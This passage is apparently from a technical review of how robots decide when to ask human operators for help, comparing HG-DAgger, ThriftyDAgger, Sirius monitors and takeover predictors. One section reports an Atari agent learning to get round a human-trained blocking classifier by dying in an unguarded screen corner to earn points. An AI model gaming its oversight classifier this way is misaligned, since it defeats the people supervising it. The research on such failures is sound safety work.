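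Doubt-triggered requests can also take more of a person's time than takeovers do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compared HG-DAgger with EnsembleDAgger on three tasks. People intervened in 10%, 6% and 20% of steps under HG-DAgger, where they chose when to take over, and in 16%, 26% and 27% under EnsembleDAgger, where disagreement triggered the requests. The HG-DAgger figures leave out the time people spent watching.

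### Why a mean misses known takeovers

Suppose the connector arm's log holds eight doubts, in order: 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The last quarter is 0.30 and 0.20, so the threshold is 0.25. At the last takeover the doubt was 0.20, so the rule would not have triggered a request for help, even though the operator thought the arm needed it.

Unless all the late doubts are equal, at least one must lie below their mean, and a threshold set at the mean will miss it. If they are spread evenly, it will miss about half. The mean is a sensible estimate of the typical doubt at a takeover, but an asking rule also has to catch the takeovers where doubt was unusually low. Chernova and Veloso average over known mistakes to set their confidence limits, so those limits have the same weakness. They also mention stricter alternatives, such as using the most confident mistake.

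The operator also takes time to react. If doubt was still rising at the takeover logged at 0.30, it may have passed 0.25 only just before the operator acted, too late for a request to bring help any sooner.

The obvious remedy is to set the threshold at a low quantile of the logged doubts, the value that only a small share of them fall below. With two late entries, the lowest available choice is 0.20, with the arm asking whenever its doubt is at least that high. This catches both takeovers, but two entries are a thin basis for a prediction. By the ranking argument that Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use to calibrate alerts, there is still a one in three chance that the next takeover of the same kind will have a lower doubt than both. (ThriftyDAgger also sets its thresholds by quantiles, but to fit a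 budget of requests.)

A lower threshold causes more false alarms. If it raises the number of needless requests from 50 to 120 per 1,000 insertions, and each request takes a minute, the extra requests take 70 minutes. By the earlier figures, asking before an insertion that would certainly have ruined a housing saves 197 minutes, so the lower threshold saves time overall if it catches at least one more such case in about 2,800 insertions.

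Those false alarms cannot be counted from HG-DAgger's log, because it contains doubt values only from takeovers. Someone choosing a quantile also needs doubt values from ordinary running, and should count false alarms per run, not per frame. If each ordinary frame independently had a 1% chance of passing the threshold, a 12-second insertion at ten frames a second would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring frames are similar in practice, so the chance per run would be lower, but still far above 1%.

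*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the threshold from the variance of an ensemble's actions during successful runs. When the variance stays high for most of a short window, a simulated laboratory robot switches to a rule-based backup controller. With an ensemble of ten networks, switching at the 90th percentile raised success at inserting a vial into a rack from 55% to 67%, while switching at the 99th raised it to 58%. For lifting a vial, success was 96% at the 90th percentile and 99% at the 99th. In the lifting task, the backup controller sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the vial, so a needless switch could cause a failure.

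The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of uncertainty score. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) studied models that recognise human activities and act only when sufficiently certain. On one dataset, acting on only the most certain tenth of cases cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Swapping one common uncertainty score for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

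### Familiar obstacles in new places

The driving tests show that doubt can identify unfamiliar positions among familiar obstacles. Every obstacle was a stationary car of the same size, and Kelly and colleagues varied only where the cars stood. They did not test a pedestrian, a moving car or a patch of ice, so the results are not evidence that the threshold would catch a new kind of hazard.

The policy's inputs would have made that difficult anyway. It received seven numbers: the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed, the distances to both edges of its lane, and the distances to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. A pedestrian might register as an obstacle at a certain distance, just as a parked car would. Ice would not register until the car began to slide. If two situations give the same seven numbers, the policy's doubt is the same in both, so no threshold would make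 it ask for help in only one of them.

Takeovers prompted by something the robot's inputs don't capture, such as a creaking housing, can distort the threshold. If a creak prompted the last takeover in the example, when doubt was 0.20, including that entry lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25. The arm then raises more false alarms without getting any better at detecting creaks.

Richer inputs don't guarantee that a model will be less certain about unfamiliar activities. Gaus and colleagues left a fifth of the activity classes out of training and tested whether the model was less certain about them. On one dataset, it was less certain about an unseen activity than a familiar one in only 35% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The other two datasets gave 42% and 49%. They suggest that the unseen activities looked enough like known ones for the model to assign them confidently to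 the wrong class. When they held out the rarest classes instead, the figure for the first dataset rose to 67%. The test used a single network's uncertainty, so an ensemble might do better.

A measure of doubt also fails to detect familiar dangers, such as the last few millimetres of a tight insertion, where the networks have been trained on plenty of examples and predict similar actions. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats familiar states as safe, and that some tasks require the expert to pass close to danger repeatedly.

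A doubt threshold does have one advantage with novel hazards. The takeovers determine how much disagreement triggers a request, but the arm can still ask in situations unlike any past takeover. If a colleague's hand in the fixture made the networks disagree strongly, the arm would ask for help, even though no recorded takeover involved a hand. But the networks all learned from the same data, so they might just as easily agree that the arm should keep pushing.

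## Training a model to predict takeovers

HG-DAgger uses a log of takeovers to set a single threshold, the level of doubt at which the robot asks for help. Developers can also use the takeovers as examples to train a model that predicts when the next one will happen. Such a model can use anything in the robot's sensor readings, so it may flag a familiar danger that a measure of doubt would miss. But it also depends more on the record, because the takeovers also determine what counts as trouble.

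### Copying a person's decisions to block an agent

In an early test of the idea, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had software agents learn three Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that earn points. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers defined the catastrophes as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

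An image classifier then learned to predict which actions the person would block, and it replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Saunders and colleagues wanted it to miss as few of these actions as possible, so they suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. Their classifier blocked actions itself instead of calling a person, but a rule for when to ask for help would have to make the same prediction.

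Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the classifier, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had done much worse. In that game, a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn, so the agent had a reason to die. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and let the Coyote, the enemy that chases the player, catch it there. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The danger was still the Coyote, but the agent's position looked unlike the training frames, and Saunders and colleagues presume that this is why the classifier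 failed.

Mistakes in the labels also raised the death rate. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the labels on the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Checking existing labels may therefore be a better use of time than collecting new ones.

The agent in this case was effectively searching for gaps in the classifier, because it earned points by finding one. A connector arm with a fixed policy has no such incentive, but it might gain one if its developers retrained the policy to make fewer requests.

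Saunders and colleagues also worked out how long a person has to watch to collect enough examples:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs per frame, ρ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to learn from. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, so the person's time came to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with such an agent, they would have had to watch it for 110 days.

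If a robot arm takes 12 seconds per insertion and one insertion in 50 needs a takeover, an operator collects 120 examples of takeovers in 20 hours. If the arm improves until only one insertion in 1,000 needs a takeover, collecting 120 examples takes 400 hours. Rare hazards therefore take the longest to learn about, even when they do appear in the record.

High scores on held-out data can also be misleading. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried a similar scheme in a small game about crossing an island without falling into the water. A classifier trained on 1,000 steps of human oversight caught every dangerous action in a held-out test, though it also blocked some safe ones. One trained on 2,000 steps made no mistakes in the test, but they used the 1,000-step classifier to supervise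 an agent, and the agent still ended up in the water 22 times. The test data probably lacked some of the positions the agent later reached.

### The runtime monitor built on Sirius

Sirius needs an operator who watches constantly. To reduce that burden, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, added a monitor that predicts trouble and calls the operator. It has four learned parts:

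- An encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers, called the latent state.
- The robot policy chooses an action from the latent state.
- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the recent ones and the chosen action. It includes a random element, so running it repeatedly gives a range of plausible futures.
- A failure classifier takes a history of latent states and actions and estimates how likely it is that the robot is in trouble.

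The policy and the dynamics model work in the same latent space, so the computer can alternate between them. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the result, and the policy picks the next action from that prediction. This is quick because the computer doesn't have to generate images. At each moment, it simulates 200 futures of 10 steps each.

The classifier learns from the pre-intervention steps that Sirius discards when it trains the policy. Liu and colleagues trained it to distinguish three classes of steps, which are the robot's actions just before a takeover, its ordinary actions, and the intervention itself. With only two classes, the intervention steps would have to be labeled as either trouble or normal operation. Neither label fits well, because the connector is often still jammed just after the operator takes control. Liu and colleagues found that the third class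 made the classifier more accurate.

While the robot works, the monitor runs these checks:

1. It measures how far the simulated states lie from the nearest states in the original human demonstrations. If the average distance is above 0.06, it makes a request.
2. Otherwise, it averages the classifier's failure score over the simulated futures and flags the current frame if the average exceeds 0.6.
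3. If it has flagged 5 of the last 10 frames, it makes a request.

A request asks the operator to watch, and the operator then decides whether to take control.

Predicting ahead makes up for the delay of waiting for several flagged frames before requesting help. In the earlier example, the connector caught at frame 52 and the operator took control at frame 62. A classifier that used only the current frame would flag frames 52 to 56 and request help at frame 56. An operator who needs a second to respond would then take control at frame 66, later than in the original run. If the dynamics model correctly predicts the catch ten steps ahead, the flags can start at frame 42, the request goes out at frame 46 and the operator takes control at frame 56.

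However, averaging over the futures can keep the monitor silent when the arm should ask for help. Suppose 60 of the 200 futures end with a snapped pin and score 1, while the other 140 score 0. The average is 0.3, so the monitor stays silent, although under the costs used earlier the arm should ask once its chance of failure passes 1.5%. The scores are also not true probabilities, because Liu and colleagues balanced the classes in training even though trouble is much rarer than normal running. A factory would have to choose its own threshold based on the costs of failures and interruptions.

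### How well the monitor agreed with the operator

Liu and colleagues compared their monitor with ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when it detects signs of novelty or risk, over three rounds of work and retraining. They kept the number of interventions similar for both. The success rates below are for the robot and operator together. Overlap is the number of time steps that both the method and a human operator marked as trouble, divided by the number that either marked.

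| Task | Success with the monitor, rounds 2 and 3 | Success with ThriftyDAgger, rounds 1 to 3 | Overlap, monitor | Overlap, ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5%, 100% | 86.6%, 90.0%, 88.1% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2%, 98.7% | 79.5%, 75.6%, 77.5% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5%, 92.5% | 23.1%, 50.9%, 57.5% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0%, 82.9% | 44.0%, 62.0%, 70.0% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

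The monitor has no score for round 1 because an operator watched that whole round to supply the first takeover labels. The method requires this operator time, which may also have given the policy better training data for the later rounds. Some of the lead over ThriftyDAgger could therefore come from a better policy rather than better requests for help.

The overlap figures are low in absolute terms. If the monitor and the operator each mark 100 steps, an overlap of 0.28 means that they agree on about 44 of them. Some disagreement is harmless, since an alarm that ended just before the takeover would score zero even if its timing was ideal. But that cannot explain all of it, because Liu and colleagues found large average gaps between alarms and the nearest takeover, measured in both directions. The gap was 89 steps in nut assembly, or about 12 seconds at the pace of the original Sirius experiments,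 and 24 to 38 steps on the other tasks.

The overlap test also favours the monitor, because it measures agreement with the same kind of human judgement that the monitor learned from. ThriftyDAgger was not trained to match takeovers. Worse, a monitor loses points for raising an alarm about a problem the operator missed, such as a cracked housing.

Task success is a more independent measure, but the evidence on it is also narrow. One person did all the supervising for each task, so the monitor may have learned that person's habits. Novices and experienced operators step in at different times, and nobody tested whether a monitor trained on one would suit the other. Liu and colleagues also note that the tasks were slow and that mistakes in them are fairly easy to undo. A late request for help does less harm in such tasks than it would when a robot arm is about to snap a pin.

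To see what each half of the monitor contributed, Liu and colleagues ran the two simulated tasks with only the novelty test and with only the failure classifier. The success rate was higher with the full monitor than with either half alone. They suggest that the novelty test catches unfamiliar situations in general, while the classifier catches small changes at critical points that the novelty test misses.

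Detecting a novel hazard depends mostly on the novelty test. The classifier's only examples of trouble are cases where an operator acted, so it would flag a colleague's hand in the fixture only if the hand happened to resemble a tilted or jammed connector in the latent space. The novelty test needs no example of a hand, but the latent state must reflect the hand's presence. The encoder learned to support choosing actions and predicting the next latent state. Its training did not reward preserving details that mattered for neither, so the latent state could omit a visible hazard, leaving both the classifier and the novelty test unable to detect it.

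### Thresholds that change with the robot's performance

The later system Sirius-Fleet deals with part of this problem. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes training an encoder and dynamics model on a broad set of tasks and then freezing them. The encoder had to retain enough information for a decoder to reconstruct the camera image, so its output should preserve more of what the camera sees. It would probably still include a hand in the fixture, but it might omit a hairline crack, which covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction.

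One policy handled all the tasks, 12 in simulation and 10 on real robots, but each task had its own failure classifier and novelty threshold. To measure novelty, the computer groups past latent states into clusters and finds the distance from the predicted state to the nearest cluster centre. The threshold is the distance at percentile θ of a set of validation states, where

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2a}$$

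and *a* is the share of steps that the robot handled by itself. (The formula as printed uses the human share instead, but that would move the threshold the opposite way from what the paper describes, and the plotted curve uses the robot's share.) If the robot handles only 20% of the steps, the threshold sits at the 86th percentile, so about 14% of ordinary states would trigger a request. At 95%, it sits at the 94th percentile and about 6% would.

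This makes sense for cutting false alarms, since a robot that rarely needs help should interrupt people less. It is harder to justify for novel hazards. A long run of good insertions shows that the arm can handle the housings it has met, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a cracked one. Yet after such a run, the arm would need to see something stranger before asking for help. The clusters also take in data from every round, so the range of situations that count as familiar keeps growing.

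The robots and operators together succeeded more than 95% of the time with the monitor running, in simulation and on real hardware. As in the earlier study, people supervised the whole first round. Five operators took part, which is better than one per task but still too few to show how well the monitor works with different styles of supervision.

Liu and colleagues also report that, averaged over five simulated tasks, the monitor's novelty test alone agreed with the operator's interventions 47% of the time, its failure classifier alone 59%, and the two together 74%. The combined figure ranged from 45% on one task to 99% on another. Part of the gain may be automatic, because two alarms always cover at least as many takeovers as one. A fair comparison would also count each version's false alarms, which these figures do not include.

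### Predicting takeovers for vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action policies give little outward sign of trouble. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) point out in *ValueFormer* that their sandwich-making robot sends the same kinds of commands whether it is working well or about to add a second patty by mistake. They trained a small separate model to estimate whether something was going wrong, using the last eight seconds of data from the robot's cameras and joints.

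Some of the training labels came from people who marked mistakes by hand, and the rest came from the robot's log of when an operator was in control. Sa and colleagues labeled the period from 1.5 seconds before each takeover to 3 seconds after it as a mistake. They left the 3.5 seconds before that period out of the detector's training because the robot might or might not have been in trouble by then.

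They tested the model on 24 runs held out from a set of 134, which contained 333 takeovers. Adding the takeover labels raised average precision, a measure of how often alarms are correct across all thresholds, from 0.38 to 0.82. With the threshold set so that 5% of normal frames raised an alarm, the share of mistakes flagged before the operator took over rose from 35% to 95%. The median warning time doubled to 2.4 seconds.

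Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the precision figures measure agreement with the operator, not actual failure. If they labelled the test frames in the same way as the training frames, about two thirds of the "mistake" frames came after the operator had taken control, and a model could recognise many of those from the way a person moves the arms. The warning times do not have this weakness, because they are based only on alarms before the takeover.

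With a 5% false-alarm rate, the model would also wrongly flag about seven moments per sandwich, because it makes two predictions a second and a sandwich takes a little over a minute. Some of those moments would be next to each other and merge into one alarm, but an operator in charge of ten robots would still get a lot of interruptions.

Even if a model gives a warning before the takeover, help may not arrive in time. Sa and colleagues found that their model's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, so the operators must have been even slower. *RESCUE* (2026) notes more generally that a monitor can predict failure accurately and still be a poor guide to action if its alarms come too late for recovery.

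Other systems for these policies get their labels elsewhere. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a classifier on how uncertain the policy was about each piece of its next movement. For one version, an annotator marked every step at which the robot's action did not help the task along. This version requested help on 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% in successful runs. A second version, which learned only from whether each run had succeeded, requested help on 11% and 1% of steps. It also made its first request later in failed runs, after about eight steps instead of six. Karli and colleagues found that these success labels, which take less work to collect, were competitive when the training and test conditions matched, but a novel hazard means that the conditions do not match.

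Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, look for stalled progress instead of copying the timing of takeovers. A model estimates the value *V* of the robot's situation, from 0 to 1, and the risk is

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i\,\big[\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big]$$

where Δ*V* is the change in value over one step, ε is the progress expected per step, *K* is the number of recent steps considered and γ gives older steps less weight. When the risk is high enough, the robot first tries to recover by itself, aiming for a good state that followed a similar intervention in the past. During training on five real tasks, this cut the share of steps under human control from 34% to 15%, and the final success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

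This fits the finding by Teegavarapu and colleagues that people tend to take over after progress has levelled off, but it would miss a cracked housing, which does not slow the arm. The factor (1 − *V*) adds to the problem because a stall at a value of 0.9 counts for only an eighth as much as the same stall at 0.2. Deng and colleagues included the factor to reduce the risk score near completion, but in an insertion task the forces are highest near completion.

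*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of trouble. It compares the robot's camera view and planned movement with those from successful runs, and calls the operator when several checks in a row find no good match. The thresholds are set using successful demonstrations held out of training. A hand in the fixture could trigger a request, but so could a harmless change such as a tray in a new colour.

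A monitor can go out of date when the task or the policy changes, whatever labels it was trained on. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that refits its final layer after every run, based on whether the run succeeded. It ranked failures better than a frozen copy of itself on four of five test suites. On recorded runs of real robots, it did worse than the frozen copy until the first change of task, and better after unannounced changes. However, the method requires the outcome each run would have had without help, which can't be observed after a takeover.

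### Predicting when drivers will take over

Road vehicles offer far more takeovers to learn from. Cai and colleagues train their score with pairs of actions from the same situation. The human's action gets a target of −1, and the car's proposed action gets +1 if it differs from the human's by more than a set amount. A further term in the training objective spreads high scores back to the moments leading up to a mistake, so that the car can ask for help before making it. With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the resulting policy completed 82% of its test drives in simulation, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. A policy trained without the further term completed 57%.

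However, the "human" in these experiments was a neural network that took over whenever its action differed from the car's by more than a set amount. The score was therefore trained to predict a rule it had almost been given, and real drivers are much less consistent than that rule.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, collected recordings from people using driver-assistance systems on ordinary trips. Their benchmark covers 162 hours and 150 drivers, with 1,793 takeovers. Models had to predict from five seconds of data whether the driver would take over within the next three. In one version of the test, the data included the pedals and steering. In another, they hid the driver's inputs and ended the data at least a second before the driver first acted.

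A standard decision-tree model reached an average precision of 0.48 when given the driver's inputs, where guessing would give 0.12. Without those inputs, it scored 0.056, where guessing would give 0.035. The best model reached only 0.070, and giving models up to a minute of data did not help. Nearly all of the apparent skill came from detecting that the driver had already started to brake, accelerate or steer.

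Even with those signals, the models were far from accurate enough for practical use. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hour of driving, the best model caught 28% of takeovers. Without those signals, the figure was at most 2%. The openpilot software, which was running in many of the cars, also predicts when the driver will disengage it. On the few test drives where Wang and colleagues could recover these predictions, openpilot scored 0.29, compared with 0.77 for their decision-tree model when given the driver's inputs.

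These results look much worse than the sandwich robot's, but the tests were very different. A model has to make predictions often to be useful, and at two predictions a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 360 false alarms an hour. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on drivers who were not in the training data. The sandwich operators presumably took over because the robot had made a mistake, while drivers may also take over to leave a motorway or because they feel like driving, which the car's behaviour would not reveal in advance.

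The test with hidden inputs would also be useful for robot arms. Suppose the connector arm's camera can see the operator, who reaches for the remote control just before each takeover. A classifier trained on those images could learn to detect the reaching hand, and it would score very well on the recorded data. But it would stop requesting help as soon as the operator turned to other work.

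## Asking on novelty and risk within a budget of requests

A model that predicts takeovers can learn only after someone has watched the robot long enough to record many of them. ThriftyDAgger, a method by Hoque and colleagues, needs no takeover labels. The robot asks for help in unfamiliar situations and in familiar ones where it tends to fail. The operator chooses how often the robot may ask, and the method uses that number and the robot's past runs to set the thresholds for asking.

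### Asking when the robot and the operator would disagree

Two earlier methods based requests on predicted disagreement with the operator. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, in which a classifier predicts from the camera image whether the policy's action would differ from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. If so, the expert takes control. The classifier needs the expert's actions only during training. In the paper's racing simulator tests, the expert was a program.

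SafeDAgger uses the same classifier to decide when the expert should hand control back, so control can switch back and forth rapidly. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) shows why this takes up so much of a person's time. If a switch in either direction takes *L* time steps, ten interventions of two actions each take 20*L* + 20 steps, while two interventions of ten actions each take 4*L* + 20. With *L* at 30, that is 620 steps against 140.

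LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's classifier for deciding when to request help. Once the operator has control, LazyDAgger compares the operator's actions with the policy's proposed actions and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, smaller threshold. On three simulated walking and running robots, this reduced the number of switches in control by an average of 60%.

Predicted disagreement is a poor measure of danger, however. A connector arm can stray far from the operator's path in empty space without doing any harm, but a millimetre's difference at the rim of the socket can jam the connector. ThriftyDAgger therefore replaces disagreement with separate scores for novelty and risk.

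### The novelty and risk scores

The *novelty score* comes from an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. It is the variance of each part of the proposed action across the networks, averaged over the parts. This is almost the same as HG-DAgger's doubt. In the earlier example with variances of 0.3 and 0.4, the doubt was 0.5 and the novelty score would be 0.35.

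The *risk score* is meant to catch situations that are familiar but difficult. Another network, *Q*, estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. The risk is

$$\text{Risk}(s, a) = 1 - Q(s, a)$$

To train *Q*, the computer gives each recorded step a target value:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is a goal state} \\ \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

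where π is the robot policy and γ is 0.9999. A state one step before the goal gets a target close to 1. Over many updates, high values spread back to the states that lead there, while states in which the policy gets stuck keep low values. Because γ is so close to 1, distance from the goal hardly matters. A state from which the robot is certain to succeed in 100 steps still has a value of 0.99.

Training *Q* requires runs in which the robot failed without help. In simulation, Hoque and colleagues let the policy attempt the task alone ten times after every 2,000 steps of training. Liu and colleagues object that this could be infeasible where safety is critical. A factory could probably accept some ruined housings, but it couldn't run unsupervised trials while a colleague's hand was in the fixture.

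The risk score is also unreliable in situations unlike those in its training data. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge this and use the novelty test to catch such situations.

### Turning a budget into thresholds

The operator sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. ThriftyDAgger then works as follows:

1. The computer calculates both scores for every state the robot's policy has visited.
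2. It sets a threshold for each score at the (1 − α) quantile. With α at 0.01, 1% of past states score above each threshold.
3. While the robot has control, it makes a request if either score is above its threshold.
4. While the operator has control, the robot gets it back only if two conditions hold. The risk must be below its median over past states, and the policy's proposed action must be closer to the operator's than it is on average.
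5. After each run, the computer retrains the networks and recalculates the thresholds.

The test for returning control to the robot is much stricter than the test for asking for help. A robot that asks because its risk is in the top 1% must reach the safer half of its past states before it can continue alone.

The budget applies to each score separately. If the two tests flag different states, a 1% budget can lead to requests at nearly 2% of steps. In a simulated peg insertion task with a 1% budget, Hoque and colleagues measured rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, which add up to 1.94%. An operator who wants a total of no more than about 1% can therefore give each test a budget of 0.5%.

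Asking for help on even 1% of steps can mean many interruptions. During training on this task, the robot made 84 requests in 86 attempts, about one per attempt.

The budget also doesn't limit how long each intervention lasts. With ThriftyDAgger, the operator carried out 4,153 of the 10,000 actions in training, about 49 for each of the 84 requests. With HG-DAgger, the operator intervened 124 times but carried out only 1,705 actions. If switching to the operator and back takes *L* steps, the burden is 84*L* + 4,153 for ThriftyDAgger and 124*L* + 1,705 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden only if *L* exceeds about 61 steps, although HG-DAgger also requires someone to watch throughout.

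### Results with one robot and with three

In the peg insertion task, a simulated arm picked up a ring and placed it over a cylinder. The policies started from the same 30 demonstrations. After training, Hoque and colleagues tested the policies both on their own and with a person available to help.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Operator actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 4,153 |
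| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1,705 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 996 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 1,540 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 936 |

ThriftyDAgger's policy learned from more than twice as many operator actions as HG-DAgger's, so its lead when working alone may come partly from having more data, not from asking at better moments. ThriftyDAgger had no such lead in a second simulated task, stacking blocks, where it succeeded 52 times in 100 and HG-DAgger 56.

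The results with help are more useful for judging the asking rule. Without help, both reduced versions succeeded 49% of the time. Help raised the success rate to 60% for the version without the novelty test and to 90% for the version without the risk test, so the novelty test seems to have prevented more failures on this task. The evidence that the risk test helped is weaker, because the full version's 20 successes out of 20 are not clearly better than the 18 out of 20 without that test. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

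Hoque and colleagues also had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight, guided by small camera images. Without human help, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with ThriftyDAgger, 10 with HG-DAgger and none with a cloned policy. With help, it succeeded in all 15 trials with both ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger.

The budget is meant to free people for other work, and a study with ten participants tested whether it does. Each participant supervised three simulated robots doing the peg insertion task and played a memory card game whenever no robot needed help. In 350 time steps, the robots completed an average of 9.2 insertions with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found more pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, an average of 33, compared with 21 with LazyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all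 three robots and could not play, yet the robots completed an average of only 5.1 insertions.

SafeDAgger might have done better with a different threshold. Hoque and colleagues used the value recommended in the racing study, which marked about 20% of the states in their task as unsafe. Their study is good evidence that fewer, longer interventions make it easier to supervise several robots. It did not test new dangers, because the robots did the same task throughout.

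### Why a budget does not limit missed dangers

Suppose the connector arm's past runs contain 100,000 frames, of which 200 were dangerous. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags 1,000 frames. If the dangerous frames have the highest scores, the threshold catches all 200 and raises 800 false alarms. If the score is unrelated to danger, it catches about two. The arm asks equally often in both cases, so the request rate does not show whether the score is related to danger.

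The budget can also be too small to cover every dangerous frame. If 3,000 of the frames were dangerous, the robot could flag only a third of them, even with a perfect score. *Physical AI* notes that the thresholds control how often ThriftyDAgger asks for help, but its effectiveness depends on how accurate the two estimates are.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) tested this in *Diff-DAgger*. They trained policies to succeed about half the time on simulated tasks, ran each policy 100 times without help and recorded whether the asking rule would have requested help. ThriftyDAgger used the 99th percentile for all three tasks below.

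| Task | Failed runs with a request | Successful runs with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 95% | 79% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 100% | 98% |
| Plugging in a charger | 26% | 69% |

The same quantile caught every failure on one task and about a quarter on another. It also triggered requests in most successful runs, because a run contains many frames and any of them can cross the threshold. At least one of the figures for the charger task must be wrong. Lee and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 21% for that task, but overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on failed and successful runs, so it should lie between 26% and 31%.

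The request rate is predictable only while the robot meets situations like those in its past runs. If a colleague's hand in the fixture raises the novelty score, the arm will exceed its request budget, and it should. But if a batch of cracked housings raised neither the novelty score nor the risk score, the request rate would stay on budget while the arm kept ruining housings.

### Harmless choices and a drifting risk score

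Some false alarms occur because ensembles measure novelty by how much their networks disagree. When a robot can go round an obstacle on either side, some networks may choose left and others right, so their actions differ widely even though both routes are safe and appear in the training data. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in a simple navigation example. They also suspect that such disagreement on the training data can raise the threshold so far that the ensemble misses unfamiliar situations.

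Liu and colleagues found many false alarms when the robot was grasping or releasing an object. People close a gripper at slightly different moments, so the networks can disagree about the timing. If three of five networks close it in one frame and the other two in the next, the variance jumps and then falls to zero, even though there is no danger.

They also found that ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success tended to rise as the robot progressed through the task. With a fixed threshold, this led to false alarms at the beginning and missed requests towards the end.

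Some of this drift would occur even if the estimate were perfect. Suppose the connector arm has a 95% chance of picking up the connector and then a 95% chance of inserting it. At the start, its chance of failing at some point in the task is 9.75%. Once it has the connector, the chance is 5%. With a risk threshold of 7%, the arm would ask for help at the start of every run and then insert the connector without asking. A better rule would compare the risk with what is normal at that stage, or estimate only the chance of failure over the next few seconds.

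Diff-DAgger replaces the ensemble with a diffusion policy's error in removing noise. It adds fresh noise to the action the policy has chosen and measures how accurately the policy's network predicts what it needs to remove that noise. The error is usually small for actions like those in the training data, whichever of several good routes they follow. The robot asks for help when the error stays above a chosen quantile of the training errors for a set number of steps.

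On the three tasks in the table, Diff-DAgger requested help in 88%, 83% and 68% of failed runs, and in 23%, 8% and 18% of successful ones. In one run with the charger, it requested help at 9.1 seconds, as the charger slipped, while ThriftyDAgger did so at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger. Diff-DAgger still missed almost a third of failures on the charger task. Its threshold is also a quantile, so it doesn't guarantee catching a particular share of dangers.

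Other methods replace the score with a different measure. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes a version of LazyDAgger that asks for help when the robot leaves a computed tube around the states an expert would be likely to visit. Computing the tube requires a model of the system and the expert's controller, which would be hard to obtain for a human operator. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model of task progress to decide when the expert should take over. The paper tests failure detection only on tasks where the expert could consistently recover from common failures, so the results provide little evidence about dangers that the expert would be too late to fix.

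### Setting a target for failures caught

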